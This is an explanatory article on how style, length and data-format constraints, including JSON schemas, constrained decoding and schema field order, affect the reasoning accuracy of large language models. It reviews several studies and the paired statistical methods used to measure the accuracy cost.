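# Do Style and Format Constraints on Chain of Thought Reduce Reasoning Accuracy?

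## What a constraint on reasoning is and how its cost is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer hard questions more accurately when they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. By default, a model writes these steps in whatever length and form its training has made likely. Companies that build on these models often want fewer words, a particular language, a fixed style, or text inside a data format such as JSON, which organizes text into named fields that programs can read. Each of these demands is a constraint on the reasoning. Some experiments find that constraints don't change accuracy, while others find losses of more than 30 percentage points. Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between models, tasks and constraints, and part from how experimenters measure the loss.

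### Why written steps help

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model samples one token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A 300-word answer takes several hundred of these passes. Because sampling is random, the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

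Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text after k passes, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". The next pass receives S_k and nothing else. Whatever the model computed internally during a pass is gone at the end of it, apart from a cache that servers keep for speed, and the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the text. Each pass also performs a limited amount of computation. A problem that needs more than one pass can supply therefore requires the model to write partial results into the text and read them back later. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board in each interval. Every written token is stored work, and theorists have proved for certain constructions that this storage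 enlarges the range of problems a model can solve.

The same paper has an example that bears on constraints, using the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), which come from counting problems. Each number can be computed from all those before it, so a procedure that writes down every term can always compute the next. A procedure that computes two terms per pass could leave every second one unwritten. Another could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, and it would work just as well, although its notes would look wrong to anyone else. Later passes need the information in some form that the model can decode.

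If real models work like this, a length limit should reduce accuracy once it forces the model to leave out results that later steps depend on, while a change of surface style should have little effect. The second prediction could fail if a model has learned to store its work well only in the kind of text it was trained on. An unfamiliar style would then reduce accuracy even though it leaves room for every fact.

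An ordinary chat model writes its chain of thought in the same visible response as the answer, often because the prompt asks it to think step by step. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that reach correct answers), to write at length before answering. This text, called the reasoning trace, goes into a separate section between special markers. Users can read the trace of open-weight models, which anyone can download. vLLM, a widely used program for running such models, returns the trace and the answer in separate fields, according to its manual page *Reasoning Outputs*. The companies behind the large closed models withhold the raw trace. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens from developers but bills for them as output, and Anthropic shows at most a summary of Claude's reasoning. An outside experimenter can measure how a constraint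 changes the answers of these models but cannot check whether the raw trace obeyed it.

### Kinds, means and places of constraint

Developers limit the length of reasoning mostly to save money and waiting time. OpenAI reports that its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem, and the developer pays for all of them. A developer can ask for brevity, choose a lower "reasoning effort" setting, or set a token budget, which limits how many tokens the model may use. If the model reaches a hard limit while still reasoning, the developer pays for the reasoning but receives no answer, so OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

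Software developers impose format constraints because a program that reads a model's output can fail on one missing bracket. Anthropic's guide *Structured outputs* lists invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types among the errors that break applications. To prevent these errors, developers write a schema, which specifies the fields, types and order that the output must have.

Demands about language and surface style, such as all capitals, no commas or a fixed closing disclaimer, usually serve a human reader. In *ReasonIF*, a benchmark of such demands, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that users can follow a trace written in their own language. A legible trace may also help people who audit AI systems find a mistake or shortcut that the final answer does not show. But Levy and colleagues caution that a trace can omit factors that shaped the answer, so a tidier trace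 is not necessarily more faithful.

The simplest way to impose a constraint is to state it in the prompt, though the model may not follow it. A stronger method is constrained decoding, in which the decoder, the part of the software that picks each token, blocks every token that would break the schema and samples from the rest. In vLLM, the set of permitted tokens changes as the output grows, so what may follow an opening brace depends on which fields the model has already written (Red Hat, 2025). The software can also stop generation at a token limit, or start the trace with a few fixed words in the desired language and let the model continue. Finally, developers can train the model until it follows the constraint by default.

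A constraint can apply to the trace, the final answer, or both, but only a constraint on the trace directly affects the work stored there. When vLLM serves a reasoning model with a schema, it applies the schema only after the marker that ends the trace, so the trace is unconstrained. Claude's structured outputs likewise constrain the response text, and Anthropic warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. An ordinary model without a trace writes its chain of thought and its answer in the same response, so a schema on the response constrains both. Two studies that each report that a model "answered in JSON" can therefore describe quite different experiments.

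### Accuracy cost and the paired comparison

Vendors present format constraints as free. In Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), the company promised output that matches the developer's schema "without any impact to model performance". That is a testable statement about a single quantity:

accuracy cost = free-form accuracy − accuracy under the constraint

A constraint's effect on accuracy is the model's free-form accuracy, measured with no constraint on how it writes, minus its accuracy under the constraint on the same questions. The difference is in percentage points, and a positive number is a loss. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) use this definition for data formats in *The Format Tax* and call the result the format tax.

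Suppose a model answers 500 questions twice, once freely and once under a constraint, with these results:

| | Right under the constraint | Wrong under the constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in free form | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong in free form | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 375 | 125 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, an accuracy cost of 5 points. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the usual tool is McNemar's test. It discards the 445 questions on which the two conditions agree and looks only at the 55 on which they differ, 40 lost and 15 gained. If the constraint made no difference, each of those 55 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the statistic, which here is

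z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained) = (40 − 15) / √55 ≈ 3.37

A fair coin produces a split at least this lopsided about once in a thousand tries. The constraint almost certainly did something.

Ignoring the pairing would weaken the conclusion. Treating 80% and 75% as scores from two unrelated sets of 500 questions gives a z of about 1.9 and a p-value near 0.06, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Pairing helps because questions differ greatly in difficulty, and comparing results on the same question removes that variation. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the paired differences and their standard errors whenever two models share a set of questions. The same argument applies to one model under two conditions.

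Pairing does not remove sampling noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates noise due to the choice of test questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently on different runs. The second is typically larger in paired comparisons. Some of the 40 losses in the example are therefore not caused by the constraint, since two free-form runs would also disagree on some questions, with roughly as many answers turning right as turning wrong. The estimate of harm is the net loss of 25, not all 40 losses. The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' finding that about a quarter of the questions their models answered correctly in free form came out wrong under a required format. They drew only one answer per question, so rerunning the models without the format would also have produced some of those reversals.

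Averaging several runs per question lets a study detect much smaller differences in accuracy. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of models that solve about half the problems can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Studies of constraints often use between 100 and 500 questions with one run each, so they can easily miss a true drop in accuracy of 3 or 4 points, and "no significant effect" from such a study is weak evidence of no effect.

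When there are few discordant questions, the choice between versions of McNemar's test makes a difference. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a JSON requirement, the model missed 10 problems it had solved without it and solved 3 it had missed. Accuracy therefore fell by 5.3 points, with a reported p-value of 0.092, which is what the exact binomial form of the test yields. Fagerland and colleagues compared the versions across 9,595 scenarios and advise against the exact form because it is too conservative. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, its actual rate averaged 2%. They favour the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed and gives 0.057 on Fan's counts. Neither p-value settles whether the JSON requirement lowers Opus's accuracy, but the exact form alone makes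 the evidence look weaker than it is.

### Three ways to get the number wrong

A grading program can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a program that extracted each final answer and compared it with the key. The program marked "10%" wrong where the key had 10, and "864" wrong where the key had 864 square inches. Such errors were more common in structured outputs. A language model used as a second grader changed 3.3% of the free-form answers from wrong to correct, and 10.5% of those in Markdown, a light notation for headings and lists. Regrading cut the average accuracy loss on this test from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss came from grading errors, and at most the remaining two-thirds came from worse mathematics. A developer whose program crashes on malformed output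 may reasonably count that output as a failure, but it is a failure of formatting rather than reasoning.

Prompts can also differ in more than the constraint. In Fan's experiments on the hardest problems of the MATH collection, the free-form prompt was 82 characters long and told the model to think step by step. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, name an approach and verify each step. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the free-form prompt and 52.5% with the JSON one. Fan then wrote a control prompt that asked for the same contents in ordinary prose, and Haiku scored 80.7%. Eight of the 36 points lost therefore came from the extra demands rather than JSON. Truncation contributed to the other 28, because a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of the JSON responses before they finished. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's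 JSON score rose to 84.0%.

Commercial tools can introduce the same confusion without the user noticing. When a developer turns on structured outputs for Claude, Anthropic adds a system prompt explaining the expected format, so comparing results with the feature on and off changes both the instructions and the decoder. Separating their effects requires keeping the prompt fixed and varying only whether the decoder blocks tokens, as Lee and colleagues did with open-weight models.

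The last error, non-compliance, usually makes a constraint look cheaper than it is. Imagine an instruction that costs 20 points on every trace that obeys it and nothing on traces that ignore it. If the compliance rate is 15%, the measured cost is

0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 0 = 3 points

and a careless reader concludes that the constraint is nearly harmless. The 15% is realistic, since Kwon and colleagues found average compliance of 15.6% when their instructions applied to the trace, against 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the answer.

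Dividing the accuracy loss by the compliance rate (3 / 0.15 = 20) corrects the figure only if the instruction has no effect on the traces that break it. Data from Lee and colleagues bear on this assumption. In their experiments, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free form. They conclude that outputs that break the format lose as much accuracy as outputs that follow it, but the figures are less decisive. If only valid outputs lost accuracy, the overall loss would have grown from 4.2 points to about 7.0 as compliance rose. If the loss were unrelated to compliance, it would have stayed at 4.2. The observed loss of 5.8 points lies between the two.

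Scoring only the compliant traces is no better, because they are not a random sample. Kwon and colleagues found that models comply more often on the sets of questions they answer more accurately, so the compliant traces come disproportionately from easy questions and would make the constraint seem less harmful than it is. A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without the compliance rate. Outsiders cannot see the raw traces of closed models, so they cannot measure that rate for a constraint on the trace.

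## Masking tokens at the decoder

Constrained decoding prevents most format violations, but researchers disagree about whether it lowers accuracy. A 2026 proof shows that, under stated conditions, blocking tokens that would break a schema cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer. But in another 2026 study, constrained decoding lowered one model's score on grade-school mathematics by 25 points. The two results are compatible because real systems often don't meet the proof's conditions.

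### How the mask works

A program called a grammar engine runs alongside the model and tracks how much of the required format the output has completed. If the schema requires an object with a single integer field, "answer", the engine at first permits only tokens that begin with an opening brace. Once the output contains the field name and the digits 28, the next token may add a digit or close the object, but not add a letter. The engine blocks the token that ends the output until the closing brace is in place.

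Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure as a loop. The engine updates its state with the text so far and computes a mask, which assigns 1 to every token that could still lead to a valid output and 0 to the rest of the vocabulary. The model computes its usual probabilities. The decoder multiplies the two, samples a token from what remains, appends it and starts again. Because the surviving probabilities add up to less than 1, the decoder also rescales them:

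p_mask(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s), for every permitted token t

Here s is the text so far, including the prompt, and Z(s) is the total probability the model assigns to permitted tokens. If that total is 0.8, every permitted token becomes 1.25 times as likely as it was before masking.

Masking can make valid output much more common. On real-world JSON schemas with 100 to 500 fields, Geng and colleagues found that a small Llama model produced valid output for 13% of schemas without a mask and for 41% with the best engine they tested. That engine rejected another 40% of the schemas.

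### How masking distorts the model's choices

The mask allows a token if any valid completion can follow it, regardless of how likely the model is to write one. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4, and the grammar permits both. Without further masking, the model would go on to produce valid output 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. With masking, the decoder still samples A 60% of the time.

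Now run the same model 100 times without a mask and throw away every invalid output. On average, 6 valid outputs begin with A and 36 begin with B, so A opens only 6 of the 42 survivors, or about 14%. This is the model's true distribution conditioned on valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, write it token by token as

p_true(t | s) = p(t | s) × c(s, t) / Σ p(t′ | s) × c(s, t′)

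where the sum runs over all tokens t′, and c(s, t) is the probability that the model, continuing freely after t, ends with valid output. Masking replaces c with 1 for any token that has at least one valid completion, however improbable, and with 0 for every other token.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the distortion with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 or a five-digit string starting with 1, and the output ended in 1 only 30% of the time. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, but after a 0 the grammar allowed only four more zeros.

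Discarding invalid outputs and trying again gives exact samples, but it can take a huge number of tries. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, instead starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the model gave to invalid continuations. After producing 00000, for example, it sharply lowers the weight of an initial 0 in the next attempt. With enough attempts it converges on the true distribution, but the first attempt is no better than plain masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp also slows down when there are many possible errors, because it must encounter each one before excluding it.

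Later methods pursue the same target in other ways. *AdapTrack* (2025) backtracks depending on how much probability the mask has removed. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses a Markov chain method that repeatedly revises complete outputs. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) lists a third approach, which extends many partial outputs in parallel and periodically resamples them.

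These methods reproduce what the model would write if its output happened to be valid. They don't directly aim at correctness, and valid outputs can be wrong. Park and colleagues report that ASAp's outputs are often more probable under the original model, which is a different measure from accuracy. These methods may also have little accuracy to recover. When Lee and colleagues turned masking on without changing the prompt, open-weight models lost 1.6 points on average, less than the 3.9 points they had already lost when the prompt asked for the format.

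### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compare masked and unmasked decoding of a final answer. They hold the prompt and the reasoning trace fixed and assume one correct answer, a particular sequence of T tokens. Without a mask, the probability of that answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a mask, the decoder divides each of those probabilities by the Z for that step, so

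P_mask(correct) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z can exceed 1, so the right-hand side is at least P(correct). Suppose the unmasked model writes the correct answer with probability 0.36, and permitted tokens have 90% of the probability at one step, 80% at another and all of it at the rest. The mask raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.36 / (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.5. If permitted tokens have all the probability at every step of the correct answer, every Z is 1 and the mask leaves that chance unchanged.

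The formula describes random sampling, but the conclusion also holds for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If the unmasked model would have written the correct answer in valid form, the mask allows every token in that answer, so the output stays the same.

This is consistent with the distortion that Park and colleagues found, because masking can slightly beat the unmasked model and still fall far short of sampling from the model's true conditional distribution over valid outputs. In the earlier example, if every valid output after token B is right and every valid output after token A is wrong, the unmasked model produces a right and valid output 36% of the time. Masking raises this to 40%, because every run that starts with B now ends in a valid output. Sampling from the true conditional distribution would give 86%.

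The comparison depends on how the grader treats invalid outputs. If every invalid output in the same example is a correct answer written as an ordinary sentence, and the grader accepts it, the unmasked model's accuracy is 94%, while the masked model's is still 40%.

Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program cannot parse it, even when the answer is valid JSON inside a Markdown code block. Their reasoning is that neither the prompt nor the schema allowed the code block markers. Under this rule, masking can appear to improve reasoning when it mostly lets the program parse answers the model already had.

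In their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-8B scored 56.7% without a mask and 90.9% with one when told to put its reasoning and answer in JSON. However, only 62.6% of its unmasked outputs parsed, so its accuracy among those was about 91% (56.7 / 62.6). Llama3-8B rose from 42.1% to 71.8% with a mask, and its accuracy among parseable unmasked outputs was about 72%. The questions with parseable outputs may not be a random sample, but there is little sign that masking improved the mathematics.

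The assumption that the trace is fixed fails whenever the schema has a field for reasoning, because the mask then applies while the model is still working out the answer. Nguyen and colleagues treat this case separately, showing that a constraint that excluded every line of reasoning leading to the correct answer would reduce accuracy to zero, and one that allowed only good reasoning would make it perfect. Real constraints allow some good reasoning and some bad, and the proof does not establish whether they raise or lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues' XML grammar, for instance, prohibited < and > inside the reasoning field, so a model could not write an inequality in the usual notation.

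Even with a well-designed schema, an engine can wrongly block the correct answer. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source engines on a standard test suite covering 45 categories of schema features. The engine in llama.cpp wrongly blocked valid output at least once in each of 18 categories, Outlines in 16, Guidance in 7 and XGrammar in 5.

### What the eleven-model experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues classify constraints by what they restrict. A format constraint fixes the structure of the output but allows any text in the answer field. A validity constraint also limits the answer, for example to an integer from 0 to 999 on AIME problems. A reasoning constraint dictates part of the reasoning. The experiments used eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, all with thinking mode off. Ten of the models solved problems, and the largest extracted answers from other models'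 text.

One task asks for the last letters of four names, joined together. The models reasoned freely and then gave a short JSON answer, and only this last part was under the mask. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows for three of them:

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
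| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |

The format constraint had almost no effect, as expected from the proof for models that already follow the format. The gains came from a schema that required exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya" as its answer. With the four-letter schema, it answered "oyaa". Because the schema supplied information about the solution, the 17.4-point gain for Llama3-8B provides little evidence about masking used only to enforce a format.

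Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on GSM8K and AIME 2026, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's AIME 2026 score by 6.6 points.

In a smaller experiment by the same group, a mask lowered accuracy when it excluded the words that the prompt asked for. Four models had to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When the mask banned both words and allowed ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though the substitutes could express the same judgement.

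### Measurements that disagree

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Three models answered 200 GSM8K questions with no format request, with a request for JSON in the prompt, and with a request plus a grammar at the decoder. Verma repeated each condition with five random seeds and turned thinking modes off, after an early run in which long reasoning hit the token limit and produced a false format effect of 27 points. Accuracy is in percent and costs are in points, with negative costs marking gains:

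| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no request | 90.9 | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| Accuracy with JSON requested | 95.1 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| Accuracy with JSON enforced | 93.9 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| Cost of request | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
| Cost of enforcement | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

Verma concludes that the decoder causes the accuracy loss and the request causes almost none. Lee and colleagues found the reverse. Much of this conflict comes from Llama, whose loss is too large to dismiss. Verma treats it as a sign that some models are "grammar-fragile". Qwen's 1.2-point difference amounts to only two or three questions out of 200, and Verma describes the constrained gpt-oss result as noisier.

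The model alone probably doesn't explain the fragility. Geng and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Without masking, their JSON output scored 80.1%, close to Verma's 80.5%, but masking raised the score to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on which of four engines they used. On their other two tasks, joining last letters and tracking swapped objects, every engine matched or beat unmasked decoding. Their schema put a reasoning field before the answer field. A difference in schema, prompt or engine settings could therefore account for a swing of more than 25 points with the same model on the same kind of problem.

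Verma's test of tool calls, in which a model names a software function and fills in its arguments, is also consistent with the proof. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy. Enforcing it raised Qwen3-8B's valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, argue that the effect of constrained decoding depends on how a model was trained. They compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, constrained decoding lowered the scores of all six instruction-tuned models by 2.4 to 11.3 points. They conclude that base models often benefit, but only two of the five did on SQuAD. Llama3-8B rose from 42.5% to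 59.6%, and Mistral-7B from 64.7% to 71.5%. The other three lost between 17 and 34 points, so the divide between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear than the paper claims.

Their main comparison also changes both the prompt and the decoding mode, because they chose the best prompt for each mode separately. In a follow-up, they kept the ordinary prompt and added only the mask. Accuracy fell modestly for Phi-3, from 72.8% to 70.0%, and for the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, from 75.1% to 71.5%. For the base version of Mistral-7B, it fell from 64.7% to 4.6%. Mistral's prompt called for ordinary text while the decoder allowed only JSON, a mismatch that the proof's conditions rule out.

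To explain the losses, Schall and de Melo looked at questions that a model got right in free text and wrong under the mask. The first token of the masked answer had a lower probability than that of the free-text answer. They infer that the grammar pushes models into wording they are less confident in. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the opening words of an English sentence are easy to predict whatever answer follows.

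*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) tested 21 models on turning short descriptions of orders, invoices and similar records into JSON. Average first-attempt accuracy was about 71% without a mask and 70% with one, but some models changed far more. Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 0% to 75%. Matveev suggests that masking helps weak models and hampers strong ones, though Qwen3-235B scored 100% in both modes and gpt-oss-120b rose from 97.5% to 100%. There were only four records, each repeated ten times, so a consistent error on one record lowers a model's score by 25 points. The test shows that masking can badly disrupt a particular model, but it is too small to establish which kinds of model are at risk.

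### Clashes between the grammar and the model's training

Parsing errors cannot explain every loss in accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries in JSON. When only the prompt specified the format, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. When the decoder enforced a schema, all were still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 were wrong only in the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry.

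This result is hard to attribute to masking itself. If a model's outputs are already valid, a mask that permits everything the validator accepts removes almost nothing, so accuracy should hold, according to the proof. Either the prompt differed between the two conditions, or the mask blocked some outputs that the validator accepts. For example, an engine might allow only one field order or spacing style where the validator accepts several. Ray's figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

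Details as small as spacing can matter because grammars and models divide text differently. A grammar sets rules for characters and for units such as strings, numbers and brackets. A model's tokens are chunks of text that were common in its training data, and they often cross the boundaries between those units. For instance, a quotation mark and a closing brace may form one token. An engine that accepts only tokens within a single unit would block it, and the model would have to produce the same characters in smaller, less familiar pieces. The grammar still allows the text of the correct answer, but the engine blocks the token sequence the model would normally use for it, so the proof's guarantee no longer applies.

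Handling these overlaps correctly takes a lot of computation. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, earlier engines needed either more than a second per token to compute the mask or more than 30 minutes to prepare a grammar in advance.

Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a blocked token can corrupt an answer. A model is about to write 89,000, but the schema requires a plain integer, so the decoder blocks the comma. The model has already written 89 and must continue with a less probable token. It may add four zeros instead of three, giving 890000, which is valid under the schema but ten times too large.

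A similar problem arises when an engine inserts required text, such as a field name, without sampling it from the model. The inserted text may end with a space, although the model's vocabulary normally joins a space to the word after it. The model must then continue from a break that was rare in its training data. Token healing removes the last token before the break and lets the model choose a replacement that begins with the same characters. Guidance, which uses token healing, scored more than 3 points above unmasked decoding on each of Geng and colleagues' three tasks, the best result of any engine. Geng and colleagues suggest that token healing may be the reason.

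Whole formats can be unfamiliar too. Lee and colleagues found an extreme case in gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model that scored 88.9% on MATH-500 in free form. Asking for XML lowered its score by 2.7 points on average, but enforcing an XML grammar lowered it by 59.4. Enforcing LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, lowered it by 28.7 points, while enforcing a JSON schema raised it by 2.2.

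The grammars allowed the model to write out its reasoning, but it wrote very little. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and some answer fields contained placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt and grammar, the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7% and gpt-5.4-nano scored 29.5%, so the grammar alone cannot explain the low score. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI's structured-output training for the newer model probably concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.

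## Schemas that leave no room to reason before the answer

A model writes from left to right, so the order of the fields in a schema determines how much it can reason before answering. If "answer" comes before "reason", the reasoning comes too late to change the answer. This mistake caused some of the largest accuracy losses in the 2024 study that started the debate about structured output.

### One question under three schemas

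Take a problem from GSM8K. Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. How much does she earn in a 45-hour week? The answer is $460, and a schema can ask for it in at least three ways:

| Schema | Output | Work on the page when the model writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | {"answer": 460} | None |
| Answer first | {"answer": 460, "reason": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460"} | None |
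| Reason first | {"reason": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460", "answer": 460} | Both subtotals and their sum |

Under the reason-first schema, the model only has to copy 460 into the answer field. Under the other two, it must do all the arithmetic internally, in the one or few forward passes that produce the digits. The answer-first output is easy to misjudge because it includes a sensible explanation, but the model writes that explanation after the answer. If it had answered 450, the explanation could only have justified the wrong number or contradicted it.

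In terms of probability, an answer-first schema makes the model draw an answer a from p(a | q), where q is the question. A reason-first schema makes it draw some reasoning r from p(r | q) and then an answer from p(a | q, r). For a perfectly consistent model, the order would not affect accuracy, because

p(a | q) = Σ p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

where the sum runs over every possible r. Real models are not consistent in this way. To answer directly as well as it answers after reasoning, a model would have to work out in a few passes where all its possible lines of reasoning lead.

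### The 2024 study and its JSON mode

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions significantly reduce models' reasoning ability, and that stricter restrictions generally reduce it more. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, one of which was choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, joining the last letters of four names (Last Letter) and tracking shuffled objects.

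The strictest condition was JSON mode, an API setting meant to ensure that the output is valid JSON. A looser condition described the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. The loosest was two-pass generation, in which the model answered freely and then converted its answer, and this scored almost the same as free text for most models. Every schema had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Average accuracy over several prompt wordings, in percent, was as follows for three of the models:

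| Task and model | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last Letter, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last Letter, Llama-3-8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
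| Diagnosis, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Diagnosis, Llama-3-8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

The results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Llama did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than with the looser instruction, and that instruction raised Gemini's Last Letter score by almost 12 points. On diagnosis, all three models scored higher with both kinds of JSON than with free text. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps with classification by narrowing the possible answers.

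Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo on Last Letter put the answer before the reason. This order, rather than the strictness of the format, caused the collapse in accuracy. The 1.8% score therefore measures how often the model can join four letters without first writing them down, and provides almost no evidence about how JSON syntax affects reasoning.

Gemini had the same problem for a different reason. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, generated 100 random schemas and found that Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically every time. "Answer" sorts before "reasoning", so the model answered first even when the developer had specified the opposite order. After Castillo renamed the answer field "solution", which sorts after "reasoning", and improved the prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93.0% on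 GSM8K with an enforced schema and 93.7% in free form. On Last Letter, it scored 81.3% and 82.7%, respectively. An 11-point gap remained on shuffled objects, so field order does not explain every loss.

*Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes Gemini documentation that describes alphabetical key order as the default and OpenAI documentation that says Structured Outputs will follow the order in the schema. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* later announced that the API would keep the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and newer models.

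Tam and colleagues added a test of Structured Outputs to a later version of their paper. GPT-4o-mini scored as follows, in percent:

| Task | Free text | JSON mode | Structured Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Last Letter | 83.1 | 76.0 | 86.1 |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9 | 76.4 | 81.8 |

Structured Outputs is stricter than JSON mode because it enforces the whole schema, yet it scored higher on all three tasks. Its scores ranged from 3 points below free text to 3 points above, differences no larger than the typical variation between prompt wordings. OpenAI recommends Structured Outputs over JSON mode, and the company's example for a mathematics problem puts a list of steps before the final answer.

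### The rebuttal from .txt

In November 2024, the month Tam and colleagues presented their study at the EMNLP conference, Will Kurt of .txt published a reply, *Say What You Mean*. The company sells structured generation software, so it had a commercial interest in the question. Kurt argued that structured generation improves performance and that the study's conclusion was fundamentally flawed.

His best criticism concerns the JSON-mode prompts. One Last Letter prompt for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but no tool name, mention of JSON or description of any fields. Software can pass a tool's definition to the model separately, so the recorded prompt may omit something the model received. Even so, the comparison is unfair because only the free-text prompt specified the expected output.

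The criticism doesn't apply to the results for JSON by instruction. Those prompts asked for reasoning and then an answer, in nearly the same words as the free-text prompts, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points on GSM8K and Llama-3-8B lost 26. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying a schema, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy recovered almost completely, to 74.7%, but Llama's reached only 64.7%, about 10 points below free text.

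Kurt is also right that the study doesn't clearly distinguish JSON mode from structured generation. JSON mode ensures valid syntax, while structured generation can enforce particular fields in a particular order. If a model puts its answer first in JSON mode, we can't infer what it would do under a schema that prevents this.

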